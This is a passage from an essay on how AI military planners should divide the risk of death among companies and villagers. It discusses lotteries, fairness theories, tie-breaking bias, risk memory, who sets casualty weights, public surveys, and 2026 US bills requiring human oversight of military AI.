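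The toss adds no deaths to Plan 1 because the companies are equally good at the job. Suppose instead that company B is less experienced and would lose 26 soldiers if it led, while A would lose 20. Plan 1 still has 22 expected deaths if A leads but 28 if B leads, so an even toss averages 25.

| Who leads | Risk in A | Risk in B | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always | 20% | 1% | 22 |
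| B one time in six | 16.8% | 5.2% | 23 |
| A 25 times in 44 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 24.6 |
| Even toss | 10.5% | 13.5% | 25 |

The even toss doesn't equalise the risks either, since B's soldiers are in more danger when they lead. To find odds that do, let p be the probability that A leads. A soldier in A has a risk of 1 + 19p percent, and a soldier in B has a risk of 26 − 25p percent. These are equal when p = 25/44, or about 57 percent. Those odds also lead to slightly fewer deaths on average than the even toss, because the better company leads more often. A designer who would accept only one extra death on average could have B lead one time in six, which would still reduce the risk to A's soldiers.

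### Why drawing lots can be fair

John Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984) asked when fairness requires a random choice, and argued that utilitarianism can't give an adequate answer. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out Broome's theory, in which a claim is a reason, owed to a person, for giving that person a good. Fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. If everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, even nothing, the result is perfectly fair.

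Both companies have a claim to the safer role, but only one can have it. A commander could be perfectly fair by denying it to both and sending each company forward at a 20 percent risk, but this would kill 19 more people than Plan 1. A lottery would give the companies an equal chance at the safer role, but the result would still be unequal. On Broome's account, a lottery is less fair than sending both companies forward and fairer than ordering A to lead. Whether a lottery is justified depends on whether the lives it saves compared with sending both outweigh the remaining unfairness.

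Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager make a stronger claim for lotteries. They hold that a lottery gives everyone a fair share of an indivisible good, in the form of an equal chance of receiving it. Tim Henning and Peter Stone object, both to this view and to Broome's, that a chance of something is no substitute for the thing itself. Piller replies that they have misread Broome, whose argument works even if a chance has no value of its own, because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally.

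This dispute affects what a planner should do after the draw. If fairness requires only an equal chance, the company that loses has no complaint. If Broome is right, the result is still unfair to that company in one respect, which gives the planner a reason to make up for it in the next operation.

Broome also recommends unequal odds for unequal claims. Suppose the strength of a soldier's claim to the safer role equals the extra risk of leading, which is 25 percentage points for B and 19 for A. Odds in that proportion give B the safer role 25 times in 44, and these are the odds that equalise the two risks. The calculation is easy only because it counts a single source of claims. Past service or a promise of leave could also strengthen a claim, and there is no common scale for them. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the weights for such a lottery are almost impossible to calculate.

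Brad Hooker, another moral philosopher, objects to all weighted lotteries. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Even with odds of 999 to 1 in her favor, a lottery could let her die to save his finger. Piller agrees that someone with a much stronger claim should get the medicine without a lottery, but argues that Broome's theory allows this, because a lottery that the person with the weaker claim might win can be less fair than no lottery. When two claims are almost equal, however, Piller thinks it would be unfair to give the person with the slightly weaker claim no chance.

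Even a fair draw can be the wrong choice. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when someone can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five without tossing because the greater good overrides fairness. If company A would lose 24 soldiers by leading and company B would lose 60, an even toss would average 42 deaths, and almost anyone would send A. If B would lose 26, the answer is less obvious. According to Piller, Broome thinks that no algorithm can replace judging each case on its merits. The designers of an AI planner, however, have to set a limit in advance on how many deaths a draw may add.

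### Objections to leaving lives to chance

Communities have long used lots to assign dangerous work. Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619, reported that Geneva drew lots to choose which priests would visit the infected during epidemics (Elster 1987, *Taming Chance*). He also discussed persecuted clergy who had to decide who would stay and who would flee. If they drew lots, nobody could accuse those who stayed of presumption or those who fled of cowardice. Similarly, drawing lots between two companies avoids implying that one company's soldiers matter more.

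Elster adds that lotteries remove incentives for opportunistic behaviour. Under maximin, commanders had a reason to exaggerate the danger to their own companies. An even toss removes that reason, but odds based on forecasts do not. If company B's commander raised the company's forecast from 26 deaths to 30, the odds that equalise risk would send A forward 60 percent of the time instead of 57.

A more practical objection is that a commander could hardly defend a choice made by lottery afterwards. Elster quotes the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who asked readers to imagine a congressional inquiry into a commander who had picked a ruinous strategy by throwing dice. People judge commanders by results, so a commander who cares about his career will avoid dice even when randomising is the best strategy. Elster suspects that people prefer "the rituals of reason" to admitting that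 reason can't settle a choice.

This objection is strong when a draw would override a good reason to choose one company, but much weaker when the forecasts are too imprecise to show which company would lose fewer soldiers. Suppose A would lose 20 soldiers and B would lose 21, and each forecast could be wrong by several deaths. Choosing A on that basis is close to choosing at random, except that the same error would lead to A being chosen every time. Elster argues more generally that people may reasonably draw lots when finding out which option is better would take more time and effort than the likely difference between them justifies.

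Lotteries also make it harder to prepare. If neither company knows which will lead the assault, either both have to rehearse leading it or neither can rehearse properly. An early draw avoids this but leaves more time for circumstances to change before the operation.

### Ties that always break the same way

A planner without a lottery still has to choose between equally good plans. Frank, Paredes and colleagues point out in *Bias in Planning Algorithms* that a deterministic planner, which always gives the same output for the same input, returns the same one every time. Plan 1 and its mirror image score the same under any objective that treats the two companies alike. If the program lists companies alphabetically and keeps the first top-scoring plan it finds, company A will lead every time, although nobody decided that it should.

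A program can remove this bias by going through all the best plans, counting them, and picking one at random, but Frank and colleagues note that this takes exponential time. It also wouldn't necessarily be fair to the companies. Suppose 40 plans tie for best, and 30 of them send company A forward, by various roads. A program that gives each plan the same chance sends A forward 75 percent of the time. Frank and colleagues would call that program unbiased, because they measure bias against an even spread over plans.

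If the companies are interchangeable, designers can have the program shuffle the companies' names before it searches and restore them afterwards. This requires only one search and gives each company the same chance of every role, however the planner breaks ties.

A program that shows staff its best three plans can have the same fault. If several plans tie for third place, a deterministic program will always leave out the same ones. Frank and colleagues prove that returning every plan up to a set cost avoids this.

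### Drawing for several tasks at once

With more than two units, designers can start from a table of each unit's chance of getting each task. Suppose company A has three platoons and needs one to lead the assault (30 percent risk), one to support it (8 percent), and one to stay in reserve (4 percent). The average risk is 14 percent, as in Plan 3. Platoon 1 led the last assault, so the designers give it a lower chance of leading this one.

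| | Assault | Support | Reserve | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10.8% |
| Platoon 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.6% |
| Platoon 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.6% |

The program must make a single draw among complete assignments. If it drew each platoon's task separately, 77 percent of the time at least two platoons would get the same task and another task would have nobody. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a suitable single draw exists, because any table of probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted mix of assignments that give each platoon one task and each task one platoon.

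To find the mix, the program picks any complete assignment whose entries in the table are all above zero. It uses the smallest of those entries as the assignment's probability, subtracts that number from each of them, and repeats until every entry in the table is zero. Here it might start with platoon 1 on the assault, platoon 2 in support and platoon 3 in reserve. Their entries are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so this assignment gets a probability of 0.2. The program then needs four more steps to finish the mix.

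| Probability | Assault | Support | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Platoon 1 | Platoon 2 | Platoon 3 |
| 0.3 | Platoon 3 | Platoon 1 | Platoon 2 |
| 0.3 | Platoon 2 | Platoon 3 | Platoon 1 |
| 0.1 | Platoon 2 | Platoon 1 | Platoon 3 |
| 0.1 | Platoon 3 | Platoon 2 | Platoon 1 |

Armies will usually want to add quotas, such as sending two platoons on the assault, at most one of them newly formed. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) shows when a lottery can meet such quotas. Each quota sets a minimum and maximum for the total in some group of the table's cells. A set of quotas is a hierarchy if, for any two of them, the groups of cells don't overlap or one lies entirely inside the other. If the quotas can be split into two hierarchies, any table that meets them on average can be turned into a lottery whose every possible result meets them, and a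 fast algorithm can carry out the draw.

One hierarchy usually contains the quotas on units, such as one task per platoon, and the other the quotas on tasks, such as two platoons for the assault. The limit on new platoons fits into the second, because its cells all lie within the assault column. A further limit of one platoon from company A may not fit. If one of A's platoons is new and another isn't, and other companies also have new platoons, the two limits overlap without either containing the other.

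Budish and colleagues give a small example of how things can go wrong. In military terms, suppose two platoons each have a 0.5 chance of going on patrol and a 0.5 chance of standing guard. There are three quotas:

- Platoon 1 does exactly one of the two duties.
- Exactly one platoon goes on patrol.
- Exactly one of two things happens, either platoon 1 stands guard or platoon 2 goes on patrol, perhaps because an interpreter has to accompany one of them.

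The table meets all three quotas on average. But if platoon 1 patrols, it can't stand guard, so platoon 2 must also patrol to meet the third quota, and that violates the second quota. Platoon 1 can therefore never patrol, although the table gives it a 50% chance of doing so.

Budish and colleagues prove that when every row and column has a quota and the quotas don't split into two hierarchies, at least one table will cause this problem. A single overlap does little harm because the draw then exceeds a limit by at most one unit, and designers can set that limit one lower. But these quotas apply to units rather than deaths, so the theorem doesn't stop a draw from exploiting a cap on expected deaths.

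The same table can also allow several draws, some much fairer than others. Suppose two companies share four missions with risks of 10, 8, 2 and 1 percent, and each company has an even chance of each mission. One possible draw gives one company the two most dangerous missions. Its soldiers then face a total risk of about 17 percent, compared with 3 percent for soldiers in the other company. To prevent this, Budish and colleagues add artificial quotas. If each company must get one of the two most dangerous missions and one of the two safest, each still has an even chance of every mission, but its total risk after the draw is always between about 9 and 12 percent.

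### A draw that soldiers can trust

The American draft shows how a lottery can go wrong. In 1940, officials drew serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, and none of the first 2,400 was between 300 and 600. Elster cites a calculation published in 1971 by the statistician Stephen Fienberg that chance alone would produce this less than once in 15 × 10⁴⁰ draws. Poor mixing also spoiled the lottery of December 1969, which set the order of call-up for 1970 by date of birth. Dates late in the year came up early too often. According to Elster, the lottery for 1971 was conducted properly.

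A lottery run by software can also be badly mixed. A common programming mistake is to shuffle a list by swapping each item in turn with one chosen at random from anywhere in the list. For three platoons, this produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, some orders must come up more often than others. The correct method chooses each item at random only from those not yet placed, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally likely sequences, one for each order.

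Good mixing doesn't make a lottery fair if somebody can control the result. Ordinary programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. An officer who knows the seed and assigns heads and tails to the companies can therefore choose which one leads. For draws that depend on a natural event, Elster suggests that one party propose the event and the other decide which outcome stands for which decision. Similarly, an officer from company A could supply the seed, and an officer from company B could assign heads and tails without knowing it.

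Soldiers can't easily check a lottery by watching its results, because people are poor judges of randomness. Elster describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which someone hands out 20 marbles at random to five children. People thought that four marbles each was a less likely result than 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, though it is more likely. Coin tosses also produce longer runs than people expect. If two companies toss a coin to decide which of them leads each of ten operations, there is a 46 percent chance that one of them leads at least four times in a row. Its soldiers may well conclude that somebody has rigged the coin.

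### Keeping the result when the planner replans

If a planner keeps no record of a draw, its objective will favor a new draw when it replans. The economist Mark Machina illustrated the problem in 1989 with a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The loser could ask for another toss, since the mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to the other child outright. She can answer that the child has already had a chance. The simplest equivalent for a planner is to store the result of the draw and treat it as a constraint when replanning.

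Storing the result also prevents abuse. Suppose the program makes a new draw every time it runs, and a commander who wants to protect company A runs it once more whenever it selects A. Company A will then lead only a quarter of the time, or an eighth of the time with two extra runs.

Sometimes there is a good reason to set a result aside. Suppose the toss selects company B, and then half of B's vehicles break down, so that it would lose 40 soldiers instead of 20. Sending A would save 20 lives, and few people would insist on following the toss. Designers could let the planner reopen a draw only when new information would have changed the odds had it been available beforehand. The result itself would not count as new information. Because A now has to lead after the toss spared it, the planner should record that A has taken B's turn, so that B can make up for it later.

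### Taking turns

When an army expects more than one operation, the companies can take turns leading. If A leads the first operation and B the second, each soldier's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79.2 percent. If A leads both times, the chance is 64 percent for its soldiers and 98 percent for B's.

| Arrangement | Chance of surviving both, before any toss | Chance once both leaders are known | Expected survivors out of 200 |
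|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both operations | 81.0% | 64% in one company, 98% in the other | 162.0 |
| A new toss each time | 80.1% | 64% and 98% half the time, otherwise 79.2% in both | 160.2 |
| Taking turns | 79.2% | 79.2% in both | 158.4 |

Taking turns leads to the most deaths because a company that has already led has fewer soldiers left to endanger. If A leads twice, it loses 20 of its 100 soldiers and then 16 of the remaining 80, whereas B would lose about 20 of its 99 if it led the second operation. If the assault needs a full company, replacements bring each company back up to 100 before the second operation, and expected deaths are the same under all three arrangements, though some of the dead will be replacements.

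An enemy can predict strict turns. Elster mentions the Naskapi, a people of Labrador who chose where to hunt by burning a caribou's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. One theory is that this kept the animals from learning the hunters' habits. An army could group operations into pairs and toss a coin to decide which of two companies leads the first operation in each pair, with the other leading the second. Over ten operations, each company would lead five times and never more than twice in a row, though an enemy who knew the system and saw who led the first operation of a pair could still predict who would lead the second.

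Armies can also track the danger each person has faced. According to Lafayette College's *Staggering Statistics*, most American bomber crews in the Second World War flew 25 missions, a number the air force later raised to 30. If each mission carried a 4 percent risk of death, an airman would have a 36 percent chance of surviving 25 missions and a 29 percent chance of surviving 30. A limit like this protects people who have already survived many missions, but it counts a low-risk mission the same as a high-risk one. A planner could instead add up each person's forecast risk across missions.

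Designers then have to decide whether to record the risks each company has faced or the losses it has suffered. Suppose company A led an assault at a 20 percent risk and lost nobody, while company B waited in reserve at a 1 percent risk and lost 15 soldiers to a stray shell. B would lead next if the planner used a record of risks, but A would if it used a record of losses. Using risks seems fairer to the survivors, since B's have faced less danger, but B may no longer be strong enough to lead. The planner should account for B's reduced strength in its forecasts, without treating it as something A has to make up for.

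Past danger can also create claims in Broome's sense. Piller imagines two people who finish a job early, so one can go home. If one did much more of the work, that person should go. If their contributions were nearly equal, Piller thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea. Likewise, a planner could hold a weighted lottery between companies that have faced similar danger, but assign the next assault directly to a company that has faced far less than the others.

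### How long to remember past danger

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare three ways of treating the past. A program can judge each step by itself, add up everything that each person has ever received, or keep a total in which older amounts count for less. The third method updates each person's total Z with

Zₜ = γ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

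where uₜ is what the person receives at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an amount loses half its influence after about 6.6 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it takes about 69. If nobody can receive more than u at one step, the discounted total never exceeds u / (1 − γ). The ordinary total has no such limit, so the number of states that a program has to learn about keeps growing.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the methods on a program that repeatedly gave two items to two of ten people. Two of the ten always benefited a lot from an item, so a program that maximized only total benefit would keep choosing them. A program with full memory shared well over periods of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than one with no memory. Programs with discounted totals learned to share fairly even over 10,000 steps. A discount factor (γ) of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but helping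 the worst-off person required 0.99.

A military planner can probably store its complete history, because few armies will plan 10,000 assaults with the same companies. Whether it should use all of it is a moral question. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice receives resources alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A program that uses the complete history then gives Bob priority until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice.

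This is unfair to the newcomer when the planner is sharing out dangers instead of benefits. Suppose company A leads ten assaults before company B arrives, and the planner adds up each company's risk in percentage points and keeps the higher total as low as possible. The planner will then have B lead the next 11 assaults. With γ = 0.9, B will lead only five times before A leads again.

Discounting reduces the problem by giving less weight to danger that A's soldiers really faced. A better solution is to start B with the danger it faced elsewhere, or with A's current total if the army doesn't want newcomers to catch up at all. Discounting also protects veterans less well than a fixed tour of duty does. With γ = 0.9, a company that has led 30 assaults in a row has a total of about 192 points, and one that has led 60 has about 200. The planner would treat them almost the same, although the second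 has faced twice as much danger.

### When fair operations add up to an unfair campaign

A planner that is fair to the companies in every operation can still be unfair to them over a campaign. Suppose that in each of 20 operations, one plan gives soldiers in A a 3 percent risk of death and soldiers in B a 1 percent risk, while another gives them risks of 1 and 3.1 percent. Maximin selects the first plan every time because its highest risk is slightly lower. Over the 20 operations, a soldier in A has a 54 percent chance of surviving and a soldier in B has an 82 percent chance. Alternating between the two plans would make the chances about 67 and 66 percent.

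Applying maximin to each operation separately can even leave every soldier worse off. Suppose one plan for the first operation gives A a 12 percent risk of death and B a 2 percent risk, while the other plan gives both a 10 percent risk. The second operation offers the same choice with A and B swapped. Maximin chooses 10 percent each time, so every soldier has a 19 percent chance of dying over the two operations. Choosing the unequal plan both times would have kept every soldier's risk under 14 percent.

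*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly argues that applying the difference principle, Rawls's rule about the worst-off, to local decisions isn't enough to make a society fair. A military planner therefore has to compare people's risks over the whole campaign. Since nobody knows how many operations there will be, it has to keep a running total of each person's risk and allow for the chance that each operation is the last.

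Those totals have to include villages as well as companies. If ten operations under Plan 1 all pass village C, its people face a total risk of 9.6 percent, however fairly A and B take turns. If a second road passed another village of the same size, with the same forecasts, using each road five times would lower the risk in village C to 4.9 percent but impose the same risk on the second village, whose people would otherwise have been safe. About as many villagers would die in total. McMahan's objection to spreading a burden onto bystanders without reducing it applies here, unless the second village would also benefit from the operations.

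## Deciding who sets the weights and limits

Someone has to make many decisions before a planner can start searching, including whether to spread danger onto a second village. The table lists these decisions for the worked case. Each row gives a rule and the setting at which the planner switches plans.

| Choice | Rule in use | Where the chosen plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts, and for how much | Fewest weighted deaths | Plan 4 if a villager counts for less than about 1.13 soldiers, Plan 1 if more |
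| How to group people | Lowest sum of squared risks | Plan 3 if company A is one group, Plan 4 if the model separates its assault half (24% risk) from its reserve half (4%) |
| Chances or outcomes | Lowest sum of squared risks, with a coin toss for the dangerous role in Plan 1 as a fifth option | The toss if the planner averages chances first, Plan 3 if it scores each result first |
| Exponent p | Lowest sum of risks raised to the power p | Plan 4 up to about 1.91, Plan 3 up to about 2.88, Plan 2 above that |
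| Gini weights | Lowest weighted sum of ranked risks | Plan 4 if the worst-off group's weight is below 4/7, Plan 2 if it is above |
| Casualty cap | Fewest total deaths, with a cap on the village | Plan 1 for caps from 1 to 15, Plan 4 from 16 |
| Order and slack | Civilian deaths first, then the highest group risk | Plan 1 with a slack of 0 to 3 deaths, Plan 3 with 4 to 8, Plan 2 with 9 or more |
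| Lottery or not | Lowest highest risk | Plan 2 if the planner must return a single plan, a draw between Plans 3 and 4 if it may randomise |

Every plan appears in at least three rows, each time with a respectable principle to justify it. Anyone who already knows the four plans can therefore choose a setting that produces the one they want, and then defend that setting on principle. An army can prevent this by having someone approve the settings before the staff has any plans to compare.

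### How the judgment moves

Without software, a commander decides how to divide danger shortly before an operation, for that operation only, and often without stating the reasons. With a planner, designers, lawyers and ministers make the same value judgment months earlier, as a written policy expressed in numbers that covers every operation the software will plan. Armies had begun to do this before AI, since the American cut-off value was also a number that headquarters agreed on in advance.

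A general policy makes decisions more consistent. Suppose one commander counts a villager the same as a soldier and another counts a villager double. Given identical forecasts, the first would choose Plan 4 and the second Plan 1, so a villager's risk of death would be 16 percent or 1 percent depending on who was in command. A shared weight removes that difference, but a mistake in it is repeated in every operation and so usually has larger effects than one commander's poor judgment. Over 50 operations like the worked case, setting the weight at 1.1 instead of 1.2 would lead to 750 more deaths among villagers and 850 fewer among soldiers.

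Setting a weight in peacetime protects against favouritism and panic, because the official can't use it to spare a friend's unit and isn't under fire. But the official doesn't know whether the villagers will benefit from the operation, whether a warning can reach them, or how reliable the forecasts will be. Designers can make a setting depend on such facts, but only on the ones they anticipate. Zając's expiry dates for caps would help with weights too, because someone would have to review the facts when a weight expired.

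Responsibility becomes harder to trace. Imagine that a programmer adopts Gini weights that halve at each rank because published experiments use them. A lawyer confirms that each plan is lawful, a minister signs a two-page summary, and a commander approves whichever plan the program ranks first. Plans 2 and 4 tie under those weights, so the order in which the program lists its plans could determine whether 10 or 16 villagers die. None of the four people chose between the two plans. The simplest remedy is to have one named official sign each setting, along with a list of the plans it would change in a set of test cases.

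Writing down the weights and limits lets other people criticise them. A lawyer can ask why a villager counts for 1.2 soldiers, but it is hard to question a commander's instinct that way. Critics need to see the document, though, and armies usually keep such numbers secret, with some reason. An enemy who knew that a planner rejects any attack with more than 5 expected civilian deaths could place its guns where an attack would kill 6. That risk doesn't justify hiding whether the objective counts civilians at all, or who approved it. A government could publish the form of the objective and show the figures to a legislative committee in closed session.

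### Who might choose

If the people at risk chose the plan by majority vote, the majority could put most of the danger on a minority, just as a planner that minimises deaths can. If all 300 voted for the plan that was safest for themselves, company A would choose Plan 4, which gives its soldiers a 2 percent risk, while company B and the village would choose Plan 1, which gives them a 1 percent risk. Plan 1 would win by 200 votes to 100. Each soldier in company A would then face a 20 percent risk, and there would be two more deaths than under the plan that minimises deaths.

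If only the soldiers voted, the companies would split evenly between Plans 1 and 4, and the village's risk would not affect the result. Soldiers' consent counts for more when only they face the danger. Companies A and B could reasonably decide between a coin toss and taking turns, since that choice endangers nobody else.

Commanders know the local situation and can be held legally responsible for an attack. But they tend to value their own troops above foreign civilians, as Zając notes, and each would choose different weights and limits. An elected government can set one policy for all commanders, and voters can remove that government if they dislike the result. However, the voters include soldiers' families, and the people of village C vote elsewhere or not at all, so electoral pressure favours something like Plan 4. A legislature answers to the same voters, though it debates in public and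 includes the opposition. It works too slowly to set a cap for one operation, but it can decide who must approve a cap and what they must record.

The villagers have the strongest complaint if others choose badly, but they have the least chance to influence the choice. The staff can't consult them about an assault without revealing it. Aid organisations that know the area and an office for civilian protection inside the ministry could both speak for them in general terms when officials set the weights.

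No single group seems fit to make the whole choice. In a workable division, the legislature would set the procedure, the government would approve a range for each weight and limit, and commanders would choose values within those ranges. Officials responsible for civilian protection could record objections. This would make it harder for any one group to shift danger onto another unnoticed, though it would not make the chosen values correct.

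### Why surveys carry little authority

A minister who would rather not choose a civilian weight could ask the public for one. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) reports the best-known survey on killing foreign civilians to save soldiers. Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could continue a ground invasion of Iran, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or bomb an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. They varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill. About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. About 67 percent preferred a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

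Someone who chose the strike only to reduce weighted deaths would be counting an Iranian civilian's death as less than a fifth of an American soldier's, or less than a hundredth in the version with 2 million deaths. At a hundredth, a planner would return Plan 4 even if it killed everyone in the village. But respondents may also have wanted to punish Iran or end the war quickly, so we can't infer a weight directly from their answers. The survey also didn't ask Iranians. And the strike was a deliberate attack on a city's population, which the law forbids whatever a majority prefers.

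The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the question about conventional bombing, with variations designed to measure the influence of international norms and law. They concluded, more hopefully, that a strong majority of Americans would probably oppose such a bombing in a similar real situation. A minister could cite either survey, which is a good reason not to base a weight on a survey.

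People look more generous in research on traffic. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed a representative German sample a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 small steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and the middle position made an accident least likely overall. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw one of 29 versions of the scene, which varied the number of passengers and sometimes put a cyclist on one side or the participant inside the self-driving car.

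On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, although this made an accident more likely. When the self-driving car was empty, they moved it about 2.3 steps for each increase of one in the ratio of passengers. Participants who imagined themselves inside moved it about 2.0 steps, so they accepted extra risk to themselves to protect a larger group. Earlier studies of unavoidable crashes had found that people wanted their own car to protect them no matter what. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a lone motorist, even though a collision would have killed either.

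Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving program trained on such answers could help to build a consensus. However, only 1,807 of the 4,104 people they asked answered both control questions correctly, and they excluded the rest. This made sense for an experiment, because the answers of people who misunderstood the task would have meant little, but a consensus built this way would leave out more than half of those asked. It is also easy for people to state generous choices when the car is imaginary.

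The more important difference from war is that road users change places. The same person may be a passenger in the morning and a cyclist in the afternoon, so a rule for sharing traffic risk can be seen, to some extent, as an agreement among the people it affects. A soldier in company A will never be a villager in C, so a survey of only one side's citizens measures what risks they would impose on others.

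Polls can still measure support for a procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* reports that 75 percent of Americans in the advocacy group's own poll wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. But people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the human should choose Plan 1 or Plan 4.

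### Menus of plans and sensitivity tests

A planner can search with many different weights and show the decision-maker the resulting plans. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so users can pick a fair policy without retraining. The training applies a generalised Gini function to each set of weights. Siddique and colleagues show that policies that are fair in this sense belong to the convex coverage set, the policies that score best under some ordinary weighted sum. This helps because the full set of possible trade-offs grows too large to list.

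The result can mislead when a planner is not allowed to randomise. Gini weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 select Plan 2 from the four plans, but no ordinary weighted sum of the three groups' risks does, because the draw between Plans 3 and 4 gives every group a lower risk than Plan 2. A menu built from weighted sums would therefore omit Plan 2, and a commander who rejected draws would never learn that it existed. Designers who forbid draws need to search for plans with the fairness rule itself.

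A menu can also be too long to help. Three settings for each of the eight choices in the table would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, but these would lead to only four plans and a few lotteries. The staff should therefore list each plan with the settings that select it. A decision-maker can then see what someone has to believe to prefer, say, Plan 3.

Forecasts need the same treatment as weights. Suppose the forecast of 16 village deaths under Plan 4 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 deaths, and the other forecasts are exact.

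- A planner that minimises total deaths returns Plan 4, but would return Plan 1 if the village's true figure were above 18. The chance of that is about 16 percent.
- A planner that minimises the sum of squares returns Plan 3, but would return Plan 4 if the true figure were below about 15.8. The chance is about 46 percent.
- A planner that minimises the highest risk returns Plan 2, and would change to Plan 4 only if the true figure were below 10. The chance is about one in 700.

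The sum of squares is therefore almost equally likely to favor Plan 3 or Plan 4, and a commander who uses it should treat the two as tied. Maximin gives a much more stable answer, but that doesn't make it the right rule.

A menu of plans returns some of the judgment to the commander, who could use it to show favouritism. A government could limit this by approving a range of exponents in advance. If the range were 2 to 3, the menu in the worked case would contain only Plans 2 and 3, and the commander would record the reason for choosing between them.

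### Written ethical risk assessment

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on responsible AI, requires project teams to assess ethical risks. *Case Study: Humanitarian Assistance AI*, part of a training tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, explains the process using the example of a planner that distributes food, water and medical supplies after a disaster or conflict.

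The team starts with a library of earlier projects. One is a program for laying out a military base, which balances many practical requirements well. According to its ethical risk log, the program takes no account of any local population unless it has advance data on the area, and could easily lead to their displacement. An entry like this would help the designer of a military planner because it records which people the program leaves out.

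The team next sets out what the system is for, why, who it affects, where and how. It identifies everyone the system might affect during its lifetime and interviews specialists, who point out, for instance, that a water station near woods may expose the women and children who collect water to assault, a danger that would not show up in a count of litres delivered. The team also decides that the software must flag any life-or-death allocation, so that a human decides and can refer the decision to a higher level of command. On that principle, an attack planner should present the choice among the four plans to a human instead of making it.

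Later in the example, the aid planner's overall numbers look good, but it keeps favouring towns over rural and marginalised communities, probably because of its training data. Aid recipients and the organisations working with them notice the problem after deployment. The operator begins correcting the more obvious cases, and the ministry asks whether to change the model even though it seems more efficient overall. The example is a training exercise, so it can't prove that the procedure works, and its early assessment misses the main fault. An aid operation can change course when neglected villages complain, but after an assault, the people with the best reason to complain may be dead or behind enemy lines. Before anyone uses a military planner, it therefore needs simulated audits of who dies under its plans.

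### What the US bills would require

In 2026, US senators introduced six bills on military AI, and both chambers put AI provisions into their versions of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Some of these provisions would apply to AI planners as well as weapons. A section of the House version covers systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute notes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that such systems would now need some kind of governance.

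The Senate text would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that they must be able to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which they use it. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions, train people to question and override the outputs, and keep a repository of failures. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) adds that systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The House version asks the Pentagon to update its own directive on many of the same subjects and gives it more discretion.

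Several of the separate bills go further on particular points:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require designated human decision-makers with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).
- Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.
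- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban three uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, spying on Americans, and killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. The defence secretary could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate were no higher than a trained human's.

A bipartisan House bill would also write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

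These rules would control how people use a planner more than they would control what its objective contains. Schiff's accountable commander answers for an engagement, but the official who chose the exponent months earlier might never appear in the record. Error rates don't reveal that choice, because a planner that returns Plan 4 instead of Plan 1 has made a different trade between soldiers and villagers, not an error. The Senate text would sort systems by the human judgment needed to reduce risks to "Department personnel or noncombatant civilian harm", a phrase that mentions both groups but not how to weigh one against the other. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI. Requiring disclosure of the weights, the caps and the name of whoever approved them to the armed services committees would fill much of this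 gap. The records of targeting logic in the Senate text would be a natural place for this requirement.

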